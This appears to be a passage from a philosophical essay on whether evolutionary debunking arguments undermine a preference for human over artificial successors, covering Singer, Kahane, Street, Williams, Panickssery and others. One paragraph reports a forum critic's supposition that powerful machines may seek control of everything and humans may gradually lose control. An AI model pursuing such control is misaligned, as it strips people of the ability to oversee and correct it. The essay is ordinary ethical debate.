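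Singer had used a similar strategy in 2005 against the common intuition that it is wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge, even to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. He argued that our ancestors could only hurt each other at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to pushing and hitting. The thought that five deaths are worse than one does not have the same kind of evolutionary explanation, since selection did not favor concern for strangers as such. Singer had already argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reason can extend concern beyond the family.

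De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for trusting an intuition. It must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must independently agree with it, and there must be no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or another process that does not track truth. They think universal benevolence meets all three, whereas the belief that we owe more to our own children fails at least the last.

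Universal benevolence implies that an artificial mind's happiness counts as much as an equal amount of human happiness. It does not by itself imply that we should create artificial minds, because it covers how to weigh the good of individuals, not whether to create new ones. Shiller needs the Future Beneficence Principle to conclude that we should create them.

The blog essay *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) objects that a belief is not reliable just because selection did not favour it. If reason evolved because it was useful, and belief in universal benevolence is one of its by-products, we can explain the belief without supposing it is true. The comparison with mathematics only partly answers this objection. Mathematicians can check a surprising result by proving it from premises everyone accepts, but people who doubt universal benevolence accept no premises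 that would prove it. At most, the by-product account shows that reason may have discovered universal benevolence.

### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their biology, though he notes that philosophers' opinions about what evolution can explain tend to match their moral views suspiciously well. He argues that even with this concession their argument defeats itself:

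1. Universal benevolence gives no guidance without a view of what is good or bad for individuals.
2. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains partial beliefs.
3. If such an explanation undermines partial beliefs, it also undermines the belief that pain is bad.
4. Any way of rescuing the belief that pain is bad also rescues partial beliefs.

Therefore, evolution undermines either both beliefs or neither.

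De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the first step. Someone who knew only that equal goods count equally would not know whether to relieve a stranger's pain or prolong it. For the second step, Kahane quotes Street, who suggests that a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. The belief that pain is bad therefore fails the same condition as the belief that we owe more to our own children.

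De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, none would have an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to arguing about why he is.

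Evolution would have trouble explaining some theories of well-being, such as the view that the good life consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths, or in a kind of artistic perfection that involves reveling in pain. If debunking removed only the beliefs that evolution can easily explain, these views would survive, and a utilitarian would have to promote contemplation and ignore suffering.

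Kahane's fourth step depends on examining the possible ways to escape the argument. The most direct is to deny that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad, but it is hardly plausible that evolution explains partiality but not this belief. Kahane adds that selection could not have favoured putting oneself first without also favouring some view of what is good for oneself, because the belief "my good comes first" would not alone have moved anyone to eat or to avoid a fire.

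De Lazari-Radek and Singer could instead say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. Many people would say that reason also confirms their special duties to their children. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that these people are mistaking an evolved feeling for an insight, someone else can say the same about pain. The third-factor replies discussed earlier allow people to assume that pain is bad when explaining how they came to know it, and a defender of partiality could assume in the same way that special duties exist. Giving up moral realism would also protect both beliefs, but Kahane thinks it would make strict impartiality much harder to defend.

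A final objection is that we know by introspection that pain is bad. Kahane replies that we may learn by introspection that we are in pain, and even what pain is like, without learning that it is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) argue that the *belief* that pain is bad would have added no evolutionary advantage, because pain already motivates creatures to avoid it. They contrast it with the belief that incest is wrong, which helps people who are tempted by incest to resist. In *Evolution and utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) points out that most people already find incest disgusting and that a few people seek pain, so the contrast is not clear. Selection may also have led us indirectly to believe that pain is bad, by making us dislike it.

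Jaquet proposes another way out, combining objective moral truths with a subjective account of well-being. On this view, pain is bad for us because we dislike it, so it does not matter that evolution produced the dislike. If we had evolved to enjoy pain, pain would have been good for us. Universal benevolence remains objectively true, and we know it through reason. Jaquet says this combination is not just a convenient device. To find out whether Charles Manson's way of life was good for him, we would have to know what he wanted, but we can know that his murders were wrong without that information.

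This proposal would let Shiller say which lives are good. But if a good life is one in which desires are satisfied, designers could easily produce excellent lives by building minds that want only what they are sure to get. Anyone who thinks such minds would be a poor replacement for humanity needs a view on which well-being takes more than satisfied desires, and Kahane can then ask where that view came from.

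### Whether creatures hate pain because it is bad

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, attacks Kahane's second step. He first argues that the belief that pain is bad would not have helped our ancestors much. A creature that hates pain will avoid it without the belief, and might even do worse if the belief made it seek immediate relief at the expense of its offspring. To debunk the belief, Kahane therefore has to say that selection made us hate pain and that the belief is a side effect.

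But this assumes that injuries already hurt and that selection then made creatures hate the feeling. Bramble thinks all creatures may instead have hated pain from the start, before injuries caused it. Creatures with a mutation that made injuries painful would then have avoided injury better than their rivals. He compares three possible histories.

| What came first | What selection then produced | Is the belief that pain is bad debunked? |
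|---|---|---|
| Injuries hurt | Hatred of pain | Yes |
| Creatures hated pain | Painful injuries | Not if they hated pain because it is bad |
| Neither | Painful injuries and hatred of pain together | Yes |

If hatred of pain came first, something other than its usefulness must explain it. Bramble suggests that pain is so obviously bad that even simple creatures notice, or that its badness makes them hate it whether or not they notice.

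Bramble accepts that the belief would be undermined if painful injuries and hatred of pain evolved together. They might have, because an all-purpose alarm that creatures hate would take fewer resources than a separate aversion to every danger. He objects that any feeling could then have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred. We can want many things not to happen without finding them aversive in the way pain is.

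This is a weak reason to reject joint evolution. Pain that our ancestors only mildly wished would stop would have protected them badly, so selection would have favoured pain that seemed impossible to tolerate. With joint evolution, there is also no need to explain why creatures were ready to hate a feeling before it was linked to injury. Bramble has described a possible history in which the belief is reliable, but he has not shown that it is the most likely one.

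Still, Bramble's reply, if it worked, would support the belief that pain is bad without equally supporting partiality, a difference Kahane overlooks in his fourth step. A mother could adapt the reply by saying that she loves her son because he is precious, and that selection made use of her ability to see this. That might explain how she knows that he is precious, but not how she knows that he matters *more* than other children, since other mothers would see the same in theirs.

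### Egoism and the evolved roots of benevolence

Other critics doubt that universal benevolence is special in the way de Lazari-Radek and Singer claim. Kahane notes that rational egoism is an odd target for an evolutionary explanation. Selection may well have led people to give *priority* to their own good and that of their relatives, but egoists think they have no reason to promote anyone else's good, except as a means to their own. In small communities where people depended on each other, such egoists would probably have left few descendants.

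Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, concludes that egoism escapes debunking at least as well as universal benevolence, because evolution tends to favour neither pure selfishness nor pure impartiality. He adds that even the principle of favouring one's kin may seem self-evident. Sidgwick denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, but Crisp suspects that most rational people would disagree with him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find support for universal benevolence in several religious and philosophical traditions, including Confucianism and Christianity. Crisp replies that benevolence in these traditions mostly depends on roles and reciprocity and is far from strictly impartial.

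Nevertheless, Crisp now leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. He imagines visiting a planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first group seems less rational to him. He thinks concern for value is a more secure basis for judgment than concern for whose value it is.

This helps Shiller only where the artificial future would be better. If both futures contain equally good lives, someone who chooses the one with human descendants wastes nothing, so she is unlike the inhabitants of the wasteful planet.

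In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that benevolence has debunking explanations too. Andes draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually respond emotionally first and find reasons afterwards. Haidt traces compassion to the need to protect vulnerable children. If he is right, benevolence may have grown out of the same parental care that debunkers use to explain the preference for kin. Andes also argues that, on the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer share with Sidgwick, evolution undermines either both egoism and utilitarianism or neither, which leaves Sidgwick's conflict between the two unresolved.

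A similar objection applies to Singer's view that reason extends concern outwards from the family. According to Cosker-Rowland, Kahane and Vavova both argue that if concern for kin has an off-track cause, a reasoned extension of that concern inherits the defect. Folke Tersman adds that impartial ethics may owe a good deal to Christianity, whatever evolution contributed. Reason may still have made an independent contribution, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot assume that a belief with no *direct* evolutionary explanation came from reason alone.

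### Cosker-Rowland's defence of local debunking

Cosker-Rowland thinks these critics ask too much of a local argument. Suppose Blake takes part in an experiment, and some data convince her that virtual reality therapy relieves anxiety. She then learns that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues, which made all of them find the data convincing. Nobody will tell her which group she was in. If a third of the other half also found the data convincing, the chance that Blake saw the cues is three in four, so she can no longer rely on her impression of the data.

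Blake would have no such problem if the experimenters had told her that the chance was one in a thousand. Cosker-Rowland concludes that an unreliable cause undermines a belief only if we have good reason to think it produced the belief. So a local debunker has to give good reason to think that an unreliable process produced the beliefs under attack. To spare the others, the debunker does not have to prove that a reliable process produced them, as long as we lack good reason to think an unreliable one did. Tersman's suggestion about Christianity therefore does no damage unless there is good evidence for it.

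Cosker-Rowland then describes two groups of philosophers who could use a local argument without undermining their own views. One group, *internalists* about reasons, holds that a person has reason to do something only if it would promote something she wants. Internalists usually accept this view because of abstract considerations, such as a parallel between reasons for action and reasons for belief, and there is no good evidence that natural selection favoured finding these persuasive. They can therefore use evolution to argue against the belief that we have reasons to favour relatives whatever we want.

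This version is of little use to Shiller. If reasons depend on desires, someone who wants human descendants to inherit the world has a reason to promote that outcome, and someone who does not care about artificial minds may have no reason to create them. The internalist's argument undermines only the claim that everyone, whatever they desire, has reason to favour human descendants.

*Externalists* think that we can have reasons that do not depend on what we want. They can make a local argument if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that selection would never lead people to care about strangers for their own sake. Many people find it immediately obvious that they should not assault a stranger, and that they have reason to help one who is freezing or in agony. If selection could not have produced these convictions, the argument does not debunk them. Because they include much about what is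 bad for people, Kahane's complaint that impartial ethics is empty would then be much weaker.

A defender of artificial successors might extend this argument, since our ancestors never met artificial minds. But the argument depends on the claim about strangers, and Cosker-Rowland does not know whether that claim is true. One objection is that evolution is imprecise, so selection might have made people reluctant to assault anyone because this was an easy way to stop them from assaulting their own families.

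Someone who debunks the kin-favouring intuition cannot easily dismiss this objection, because the revised first premise depends on feelings for relatives and group members spreading to others. If this spread counts as an evolutionary explanation of concern for the whole species, the debunker must accept a similar explanation of concern for strangers in agony, and perhaps for artificial minds in agony.

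Local arguments can only undermine belief in particular kinds of reasons, including non-derivative reasons to favour relatives. Some forms of egoism survive, as do some duties that don't depend on producing the best results. Cosker-Rowland does not claim that local arguments can establish utilitarianism.

### What this means for artificial successors

Suppose first that any good evolutionary explanation undermines a moral belief. The kin-favouring intuition then loses its support, at least as far as evolution explains it, but so does the belief that suffering is bad. Shiller can no longer argue that artificial creatures would have better lives because they would be happier and healthier. Those who fear artificial successors can no longer rely on the belief that it would be bad for living people to suffer or die in the transition. If the ascetic view of well-being survived, it might even favour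 artificial minds, which could contemplate philosophical truths without bodily needs such as hunger, but few people on either side would want to rest their case on that view.

Suppose people may keep the belief that suffering is bad because it still seems true after reflection. Shiller then has his premises about well-being, but someone who still finds it obvious after reflection that human descendants matter more may keep that belief too. Whether it rules out replacement depends on how much more they matter. Suppose the same resources could support ten billion humans with a well-being of 50 each, or thirty billion artificial minds with a well-being of 80 each. If well-being simply adds up, the artificial total is 4.8 times as large. Someone who counts human well-being double should still prefer the artificial future. To prefer the human one, they would have to give human well-being more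 than 4.8 times the weight or refuse to trade it off at all. If the two totals were equal, however, even slight extra weight would favour the humans.

The debunker can avoid both results by giving up the claim that an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine a belief. A better reason to distrust evolved favouritism is that it produces contradictory beliefs about who matters most, as the ten tribes illustrated. Beliefs about pain do not conflict in this way, because my pain can be bad for me and yours bad for you. So the debunker has a reason to doubt that descendants matter more from everyone's point of view, but can still believe that suffering is bad. Kahane's dilemma does not rule this out, since it is aimed at people who object to partial beliefs simply because evolution explains them.

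Casting doubt on favouritism does not establish that everyone's good counts equally, which needs a separate argument. Utilitarians have offered some that do not depend on evolution. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Special Obligations Objection*, describe a case from Parfit in which two parents must each choose, without communicating, between giving their own child a small benefit and enabling the other parent to give the other child a larger one. Each parent does better for their own child by choosing the small benefit, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, both children end up worse off than if neither had. Humans and artificial minds who each favoured their own kind could likewise both end up worse off.

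Parfit's case shows that partiality can defeat its own aims, but as Chappell and Meissner acknowledge, a defender could respond by giving up partiality only in such cases. They also argue that anyone who gives extra weight to their own child must decide how many other children's lives would outweigh that child's, and that any particular number seems arbitrary. Someone who gives extra weight to human well-being faces the same problem, since they must explain why it should count double rather than, for example, five times as much. But moderate views on many other matters also draw lines that seem somewhat arbitrary, so this difficulty doesn't refute partiality.

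## Endorsing an evolved preference without claiming moral truth

Someone can accept every argument so far and still want humans rather than artificial minds to inherit the world. The debunking argument gives a reason to doubt the belief that human descendants matter more, so it doesn't apply to a person who simply wants them to come next and doesn't claim that morality requires it.

Panickssery defended this position in 2025. People who welcome artificial successors often ask her why she defines value so arbitrarily that it requires biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but says she doesn't rely on one. She opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks biology hardwired into her. She compares this to preferring her relatives to random people with similar traits, and says she would not sterilise or kill her relatives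 so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their places. She would think it worth trying to build a good artificial successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but she objects to choosing one when humans could carry on.

Her preference could still rest on a factual mistake. If she favoured humans only because she thought machines could never love anyone, evidence that machines can love would remove her reason. But if she favours humans for their own sake, her preference doesn't depend on such a belief, and learning how it evolved gives her no mistake to correct.

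### What Panickssery wants to preserve

Panickssery accepts very gradual change in humans, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story about chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Both histories end with better creatures, and neither requires killing off the apes, but the apes have descendants only in the first.

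She is less sure about faster routes. Suppose a computer ran perfect simulations of her and her family very fast, and their distant descendants later left the simulation to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be acceptable if every generation in between really lived, because she values her children apart from their ability to produce grandchildren. She might even agree to edit herself gene by gene into her own distant descendant, if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

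The first of these cases shows that Panickssery's preference is not strictly for biological descendants, since nobody in the simulation reproduces biologically. She seems to want an unbroken line in which nobody replaces anybody else. Kin selection may explain why parents and children matter so much to her, but it can hardly explain why she would include simulated ones.

One of her readers asked what "my kind" means. It might mean shared DNA, shared culture or an unbroken chain of free choices. The reader asked whether her grandchildren could adopt a genetically distant human, or a friendly alien, and argued that anyone content for grandchildren to replace her is already a kind of successionist and disagrees only about the terms. Another reader replied with a parody, that by the same reasoning anyone willing to be harsh to evil people is in favour of bad things and disagrees only about the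 terms. The parody is fair, because people can love their families without being able to say exactly who belongs to them. But the vagueness matters for simulated people and for machines that humans have raised, because those cases depend on what "my kind" means and the phrase is too vague to settle them.

### Value that depends on attitudes

Panickssery could make the bolder claim that she has good *reason* to favour human descendants. This claim is again open to debunking if moral realism is true, but it may not be if reasons depend on people's attitudes, because there would then be no independent truth that evolved preferences could fail to match.

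Street, whose dilemma threatens only realists, sketches a constructivist view of this kind. On this view, someone has a reason to do something if she would judge in *reflective equilibrium* that she has it, that is, after testing her evaluative judgments against each other and revising them until they fit together. Natural selection, culture and accident supply the judgments she starts with, and which evaluative claims are true for her depends on which of those judgments survive.

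Street uses the example of a broken bone. A realist may say that breaking one's bones is bad and that selection equipped us to notice this. Street says that selection led us to *take* it to be bad, and that it is bad because this judgment holds up when we examine it in light of our other values. Both accounts explain why evolved beliefs and evaluative truths coincide, but Street's doesn't assume that our ancestors could detect those truths. On her account, premise 2 of the debunking argument fails in its original form, because selection helped to create the truth in question.

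On this view, people can still be wrong about what they have reason to do. Street describes a man who thinks that a person's membership of an out-group is a reason to treat that person worse. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgment in reflective equilibrium, however sure of it he feels now. Suppose, similarly, that Anna thinks humans should inherit the world, but also that nobody's claims should depend on the body they were born with. After thinking it through, she keeps the second judgment and drops the first. By her own standards, she never had a reason to favour human successors. Her neighbour Ben starts with different values and still prefers human successors after thinking it through, so he does have a reason to favour them.

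Evolution may still matter when Anna reflects on her preference. If she distrusts any feeling that would have favoured whichever side she was on, learning about tribalism gives her a reason to revise that preference. The debunking argument then relies on something else she values, so it will not persuade someone who lacks that distrust.

Constructivism therefore supports less than many defenders of human successors want. It can establish that Ben has reason to favour human descendants, but not that they matter more from everyone's point of view. It may not even settle what people who are torn have reason to do. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when someone's judgments conflict, constructivism implausibly implies that she has no reason for any of her options. Many people who think about artificial successors probably have conflicting judgments, since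 they believe both that any conscious being's happiness counts equally and that humanity should not step aside.

### Korsgaard and Frankfurt on reflection and love

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role. A dog that sees a rabbit chases it, but a person who feels an urge can step back and ask whether to act on it. In Korsgaard's view, the urge gives the person a reason to act only if she can endorse it after reflection. Learning how the urge arose does not settle whether she can endorse it. Suppose moral feelings exist because they helped preserve the species. Someone who feels morally required to risk her life could accept this explanation and still wonder whether to do it.

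*Reflective endorsement* means continuing to hold an attitude after learning its origin and comparing it with one's other values. One way to test for it is to imagine offering someone a pill that would remove the attitude. Hardly any parent who had read Hamilton on kin selection would take a pill that made them love their own children no more than anybody else's. Panickssery would presumably refuse one that made her indifferent between human and artificial successors. But a contented racist might also refuse a pill that removed his racism, so refusing the pill doesn't show that an attitude is morally correct.

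Korsgaard has an answer to the racist that Street's constructivist lacks. She argues that reasoning about what to do already commits a person to valuing the capacity to reflect and choose ends, in herself and in everyone else who has it. Following Kant, she calls this capacity "humanity", but it doesn't depend on species, so an artificial mind could presumably have it. On this view, someone might be able to keep her preference for human descendants, but she must not treat reflective machines as mere tools. Other constructivists, who follow David Hume in starting from whatever a person happens to value, deny that reasoning commits anyone to valuing this capacity in everyone who has it. They accept that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

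Harry Frankfurt holds that some attitudes create reasons without our having to endorse them first. He says he loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing about their characters, and that they are specially valuable to him because he loves them, not the reverse. If a parent learns that the neighbours' daughter is cleverer and kinder than her own, this has no bearing on whom she should love. If love is not a judgment of merit, evolution cannot have made it a false judgment.

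Frankfurt's account of love fits Panickssery's refusal to exchange her relatives for better people. It fits concern for the distant future less well, because nobody now loves the people of the year 10,000 as individuals. Frankfurt allows that people can love a country or a tradition, so perhaps someone can love humanity in that way. But people could also love machines. One of Panickssery's readers, who denied being a successionist, said he would want to meet any successors and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play and learn before accepting them. He thought we might create beings who evoked more love than humans do. Anyone who came to love them would have the kind of reason Frankfurt describes for wanting them to flourish.

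### Williams on the human prejudice

Panickssery treats the attachment to one's own kind as a personal preference. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends it as part of ethics. He begins by rejecting the idea that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic scale of importance, so people who lament humanity's insignificance are wrong to assume that we score badly on one. Humans are important to *us*, and saying so does not imply that they are more important in an absolute sense.

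Critics reply that "she's human" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams points out that people have used the two reasons differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom cited race alone. They also claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false and served to keep the system going. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing any further fact about them. Williams concedes that this difference does not prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

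Some philosophers would base moral concern on qualities such as self-awareness and rationality instead of on being human. Williams asks why those qualities should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human counts too, since we also value that. If they count because they make the world better regardless of what we value, the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of value, which Williams rejects. Someone who welcomes artificial minds because they are intelligent or happy therefore has to justify that preference in the same way as someone who favours humans.

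Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imagined being who takes on everyone's suffering equally, which many utilitarians use to correct our bias. He says that taking on all that suffering for even a few seconds would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. Peter Singer replied that the observer would take on happiness as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet destroyed. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that an observer anything like us would be too tormented for the pleasures to console it much. Singer's argument seems stronger, because we can know that losing a million lives is worse than losing a thousand even though nobody can feel the loss of a million.

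Williams ends by imagining benevolent, reasonable visitors from space who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he thinks is an ethical idea we already have. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature we know of could make the same appeal for its own species.

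He then considers a harder case, in which the visitors, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who want principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure they weren't giving in to another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

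Grau quotes Singer's answer to "Which side are you on?", which is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing us, but said that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to side with our species. A defender of Williams can answer that what is right always depends on the standards that some group of creatures has. Singer can reply that our own standards already include avoiding injustice and misery, and that we sometimes follow them against our own group, as when people betray their countries for good reasons. So even without a cosmic point of view, choosing a side is not purely a matter of loyalty.

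Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. He says we probably wouldn't mind very much, so species can't be what matters to us. Grau replies that Williams was using the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense.

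The reply successfully defends Williams's position, but it doesn't justify excluding artificial minds for lacking human ancestors. If people made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, loyalty to humanity need not depend on biological descent. It might extend to artificial minds who had lived among us long enough and exclude biological descendants who had changed beyond recognition.

Group loyalty also has a bad history. Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with it, and observes that critically minded people tend to accept it in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones. Humans would be the subordinate group if we faced visitors with the power to remove us, but the dominant one in relation to the first conscious machines, which we could copy, edit and switch off.

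### Which evolved attitudes to keep

If an evolved preference needs no justification beyond the fact that people have it, hatred and aggression seem to need none either. One of Panickssery's readers made this objection, saying that he had a hardwired desire to defeat and hurt anyone who vigorously opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. Another reader called the comparison misleading, because some evolved drives no longer serve any purpose and sabotage the other things we want, while we can keep others without sacrificing anything. The first reader answered that his preference for humans did conflict with other things he wanted, including happiness of every kind and a great variety of minds. He concluded that having a drive is different from endorsing it.

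This exchange suggests that an evolved attitude is worth keeping if it meets two conditions. The person would still hold it after learning the truth about its causes and its objects, and keeping it would not sacrifice more of what she values than losing it would. Love of one's children easily meets both. A father who learns about kin selection doesn't discover that he was wrong about his son, and losing his love would ruin much else that he cares about. The desire to hurt opponents usually fails the second condition, since people lose friends, jobs and self-respect over it.

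Racism mostly fails both conditions too. It generally depends on false beliefs about other people, and many racists also believe in fairness and would be outraged to receive the treatment they recommend. But imagine a man who has no false beliefs about other races and no commitment to fairness. He prefers that the people of the future be white, without claiming that white people are better. He thinks evolution gave him this preference, and on reflection he is happy with it. He meets both conditions, and his position sounds uncomfortably like Panickssery's.

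Rejecting the white man's preference requires a third condition. An attitude passes if people outside the favoured group could reasonably accept our acting on it, given that they may act on a similar attitude of their own. Love of one's children passes because every parent can allow other parents the same devotion, but some ways of acting on it fail, as when a manager gives his son a job that someone else has earned. The condition therefore applies more to what people do out of an attitude than to the attitude itself. The white man's preference fails as soon as he tries to bring about the future he wants, because he would have to prevent other people from having children or deny their children a place in the world.

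Applied to successors, the third condition separates two wishes that are easy to confuse. The first is that humans still exist in the distant future. Artificial minds could reasonably accept this, just as humans could accept that artificial minds want some of their own kind to survive. The second is that *only* humans inherit the world. Nobody is in a position to complain about this wish while no conscious machines exist, but once they do, acting on it would mean excluding or eliminating them, and the wish would be hard to distinguish from the white man's. Most of what Panickssery says concerns the first wish. She is refusing to be replaced, and her comparison with the family supports that refusal far better than it would support reserving the world for humans.

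The third condition does not follow from reflective endorsement alone. Korsgaard would say that anyone who reasons is committed to something like it. A Humean constructivist can apply it only to people who already care whether others could accept their actions. Most people do care about this, but anyone who relies on the condition is doing more than reporting a preference.

### Hanson's question about origins

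In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson approaches the same problem through the causes of our values. He argues that our values developed for the situations we normally face and give little guidance about very strange ones, such as a world full of artificial minds. To extend them, we have to decide which of the influences that formed us are part of who we are and which were random errors. At one extreme, a person could embrace every influence, including the accidents behind each past choice. At the other, she could see herself as a product of genetic and cultural selection whose basic aim is to keep winning, and treat anything about her that would not help her descendants be selected in the long run as an error to remove.

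Most people want something in between, but Hanson cannot find a satisfactory principle for drawing the line. Embracing every accident seems hard to accept, so he leans towards winning.

Two of Hanson's readers objected. One wrote that a person can consistently apply their values to the far future while knowing that those values are accidents of biology and history. Unless there are objective moral facts, this reader argued, it is only a choice, like whether to eat a piece of cake. The other reader described two futures. In one, Hanson's descendants have become small, mindless rodents, which an alien race is fond of and carries all over the galaxy. In the other, far fewer descendants survive, confined to Earth, but they are intelligent. The rodents are clearly winning, but the reader expected Hanson to choose the intelligent descendants.

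If our distant descendants evolved into rodent-like animals, they would have an unbroken chain of biological reproduction back to living humans, but hardly anyone would regard them as worthy heirs. This is a problem for anyone who says that descent is what matters. Descent could still count for something, since someone might want heirs who are both descended from us and intelligent. But that person would still have to choose if the only options were unintelligent descendants and kind, intelligent minds with no human ancestors.

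The criterion in the previous part partly answers Hanson. Under it, we judge an attitude by how well it stands up to facts, to a person's other values and to other people, and we don't need to identify some causes as the real self. The fact that selection produced us is no more a reason to make winning our aim than the fact that a man's parents met in a brewery is a reason for him to become a brewer. But the criterion will not give everyone the same result, because people have different values.

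### People who lack the preference

Panickssery's position gives people who don't share her preference no reason to adopt it. She says it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to their own, but she hopes that most people, like her, want their own families and species to continue. Some people don't share that preference. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of artificial minds, and didn't expect either to be closer to his values than the other. Panickssery can tell him that his view is unusual, but her position gives her no grounds for saying he is mistaken.

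She may still be able to persuade him. Savulescu complained that if reasons depend on what people care about, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that for Williams, what people have reason to do depends on where sound deliberation, including imagination, could lead them from all their existing loyalties, projects and emotional habits. Someone indifferent to future humans may love a language, a kind of music or a stretch of coast. Thinking about who will speak that language, play that music or walk that coast after his death might lead him to care about those people. But it might equally lead him to hope for artificial minds who loved the same things.

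Another contributor to the 2026 discussion argued that this kind of position leads to succession anyway. The essay under discussion had said that people need no objective reasons to have goals or to defend their own part of the universe. The critic replied that AI developers also have goals, such as building extremely powerful machines, and that those machines will have goals too, perhaps including control of everything. If all desires are equally valid, whoever is strongest will prevail, and humans will not be the strongest for long. A rule against aggression might not prevent this, since humans could gradually lose control of the world without anyone violating their property rights. But if defenders of humanity appeal to a standard that makes some outcomes better than others, the critic said, they have to admit that replacement might be best.

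Someone can deny that a goal needs an objective justification without treating all goals as equal or letting the strongest win. A woman who wants humans to continue may also want laws, elections and treaties to settle disputes over goals, and she can vote against the developers or support a ban on what they are building. If most people agree with her, a democratic government has good reason to listen, whatever the origin of their preference. The critic is right, though, that she has no argument to offer a developer who doesn't share her goals. She can only tell him that she and others will try to stop him, and whether they succeed depends on how much power they still have.

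A preference for one's own kind also does not settle how others may be treated. McMahan makes this point against Williams in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former doctoral supervisor. He accepts that a parent has a much stronger reason to help or protect her own child than to help or protect a stranger, but her reason not to *kill* the stranger is not much weaker than her reason not to kill her child. He argues that special ties can justify giving extra help without making harm easier to justify. McMahan was writing about animals, and he also doubts that belonging to the same species is much of a tie. But his objection applies to artificial minds even if that tie is strong.

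One of Panickssery's readers argued that possible AIs have no preferences for us to frustrate, so we do them no wrong by never creating them. Another was unconvinced, because he was very glad to exist and thought similar beings would be too. Even if the first reader is right, the argument justifies only a decision made before the machines exist. Williams thought that with animals the only question could be how we should treat them, because they cannot argue back. He said that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent visitors from space would have seriously underestimated the problem. Conscious machines that could ask for a share of the future would put us in that situation, and we could not answer them by saying that we prefer our own kind.

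## Whether parenthood, ancestry or shared humanity gives reasons for partiality

If being someone's parent, ancestor or fellow human gives people real reasons to favour that person, then Premise 4, that the kin-favouring intuition has no independent support, is false, and the case for preferring human successors to machines is stronger. Philosophers have several accounts of why people may put their families first. But in ordinary families the genetic tie comes with years of living together, so we need unusual cases, where one is present without the other, to tell which of the two these accounts support as a reason for partiality.

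### Three accounts of partiality

Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* presents the main accounts of partiality through an example from the philosopher Simon Keller. Two houses are on fire, one with your parents inside and the other with two strangers, and you can reach only one. On the *projects view*, you may save your parents because they are *yours*, and caring for them is one of the commitments you have built your life around. On the *relationships view*, the reason is that they are your *parents*. On the *individuals view*, which Keller defends, the reason is that they are Mike and Jean, the particular people your parents happen to be.

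The projects view can support partiality based on genetic ties, but only for people who already care about those ties. A man who wants to found a dynasty needs genetic heirs, whereas a violin maker who wants her methods to survive may have more reason to favour her apprentices than her children. Since the reasons depend on what each person cares about, this view adds little to the constructivist defence of Ben's preference for human successors.

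The relationships view is more promising. Douglas (2019), in *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, describes Samuel Scheffler's version, on which people have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and giving the other person's needs extra weight is part of having such a relationship. This leaves open which relationships count. Niko Kolodny (2010) wants to explain why family and friendship give people reasons for partiality when belonging to the same race does not. The question is pressing for anyone who wants to favour successors by descent, because sharing remote ancestors with a stranger looks more like sharing a race than like friendship.

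Kolodny argues that most such reasons come from a history of encounters. A traveller who is helped by a different stranger each day owes each of them thanks, but can move on after returning the favour. A traveller who receives the same help from one companion has a lasting reason to care about that companion. Kolodny says that this reason *resonates* with the reason to thank the strangers, meaning that it calls for a similar response, but one that reflects the importance of having shared the whole history with one person. He also thinks that people owe some solidarity to those with a similar history or situation, such as those who worked for the same cause or attended the same school.

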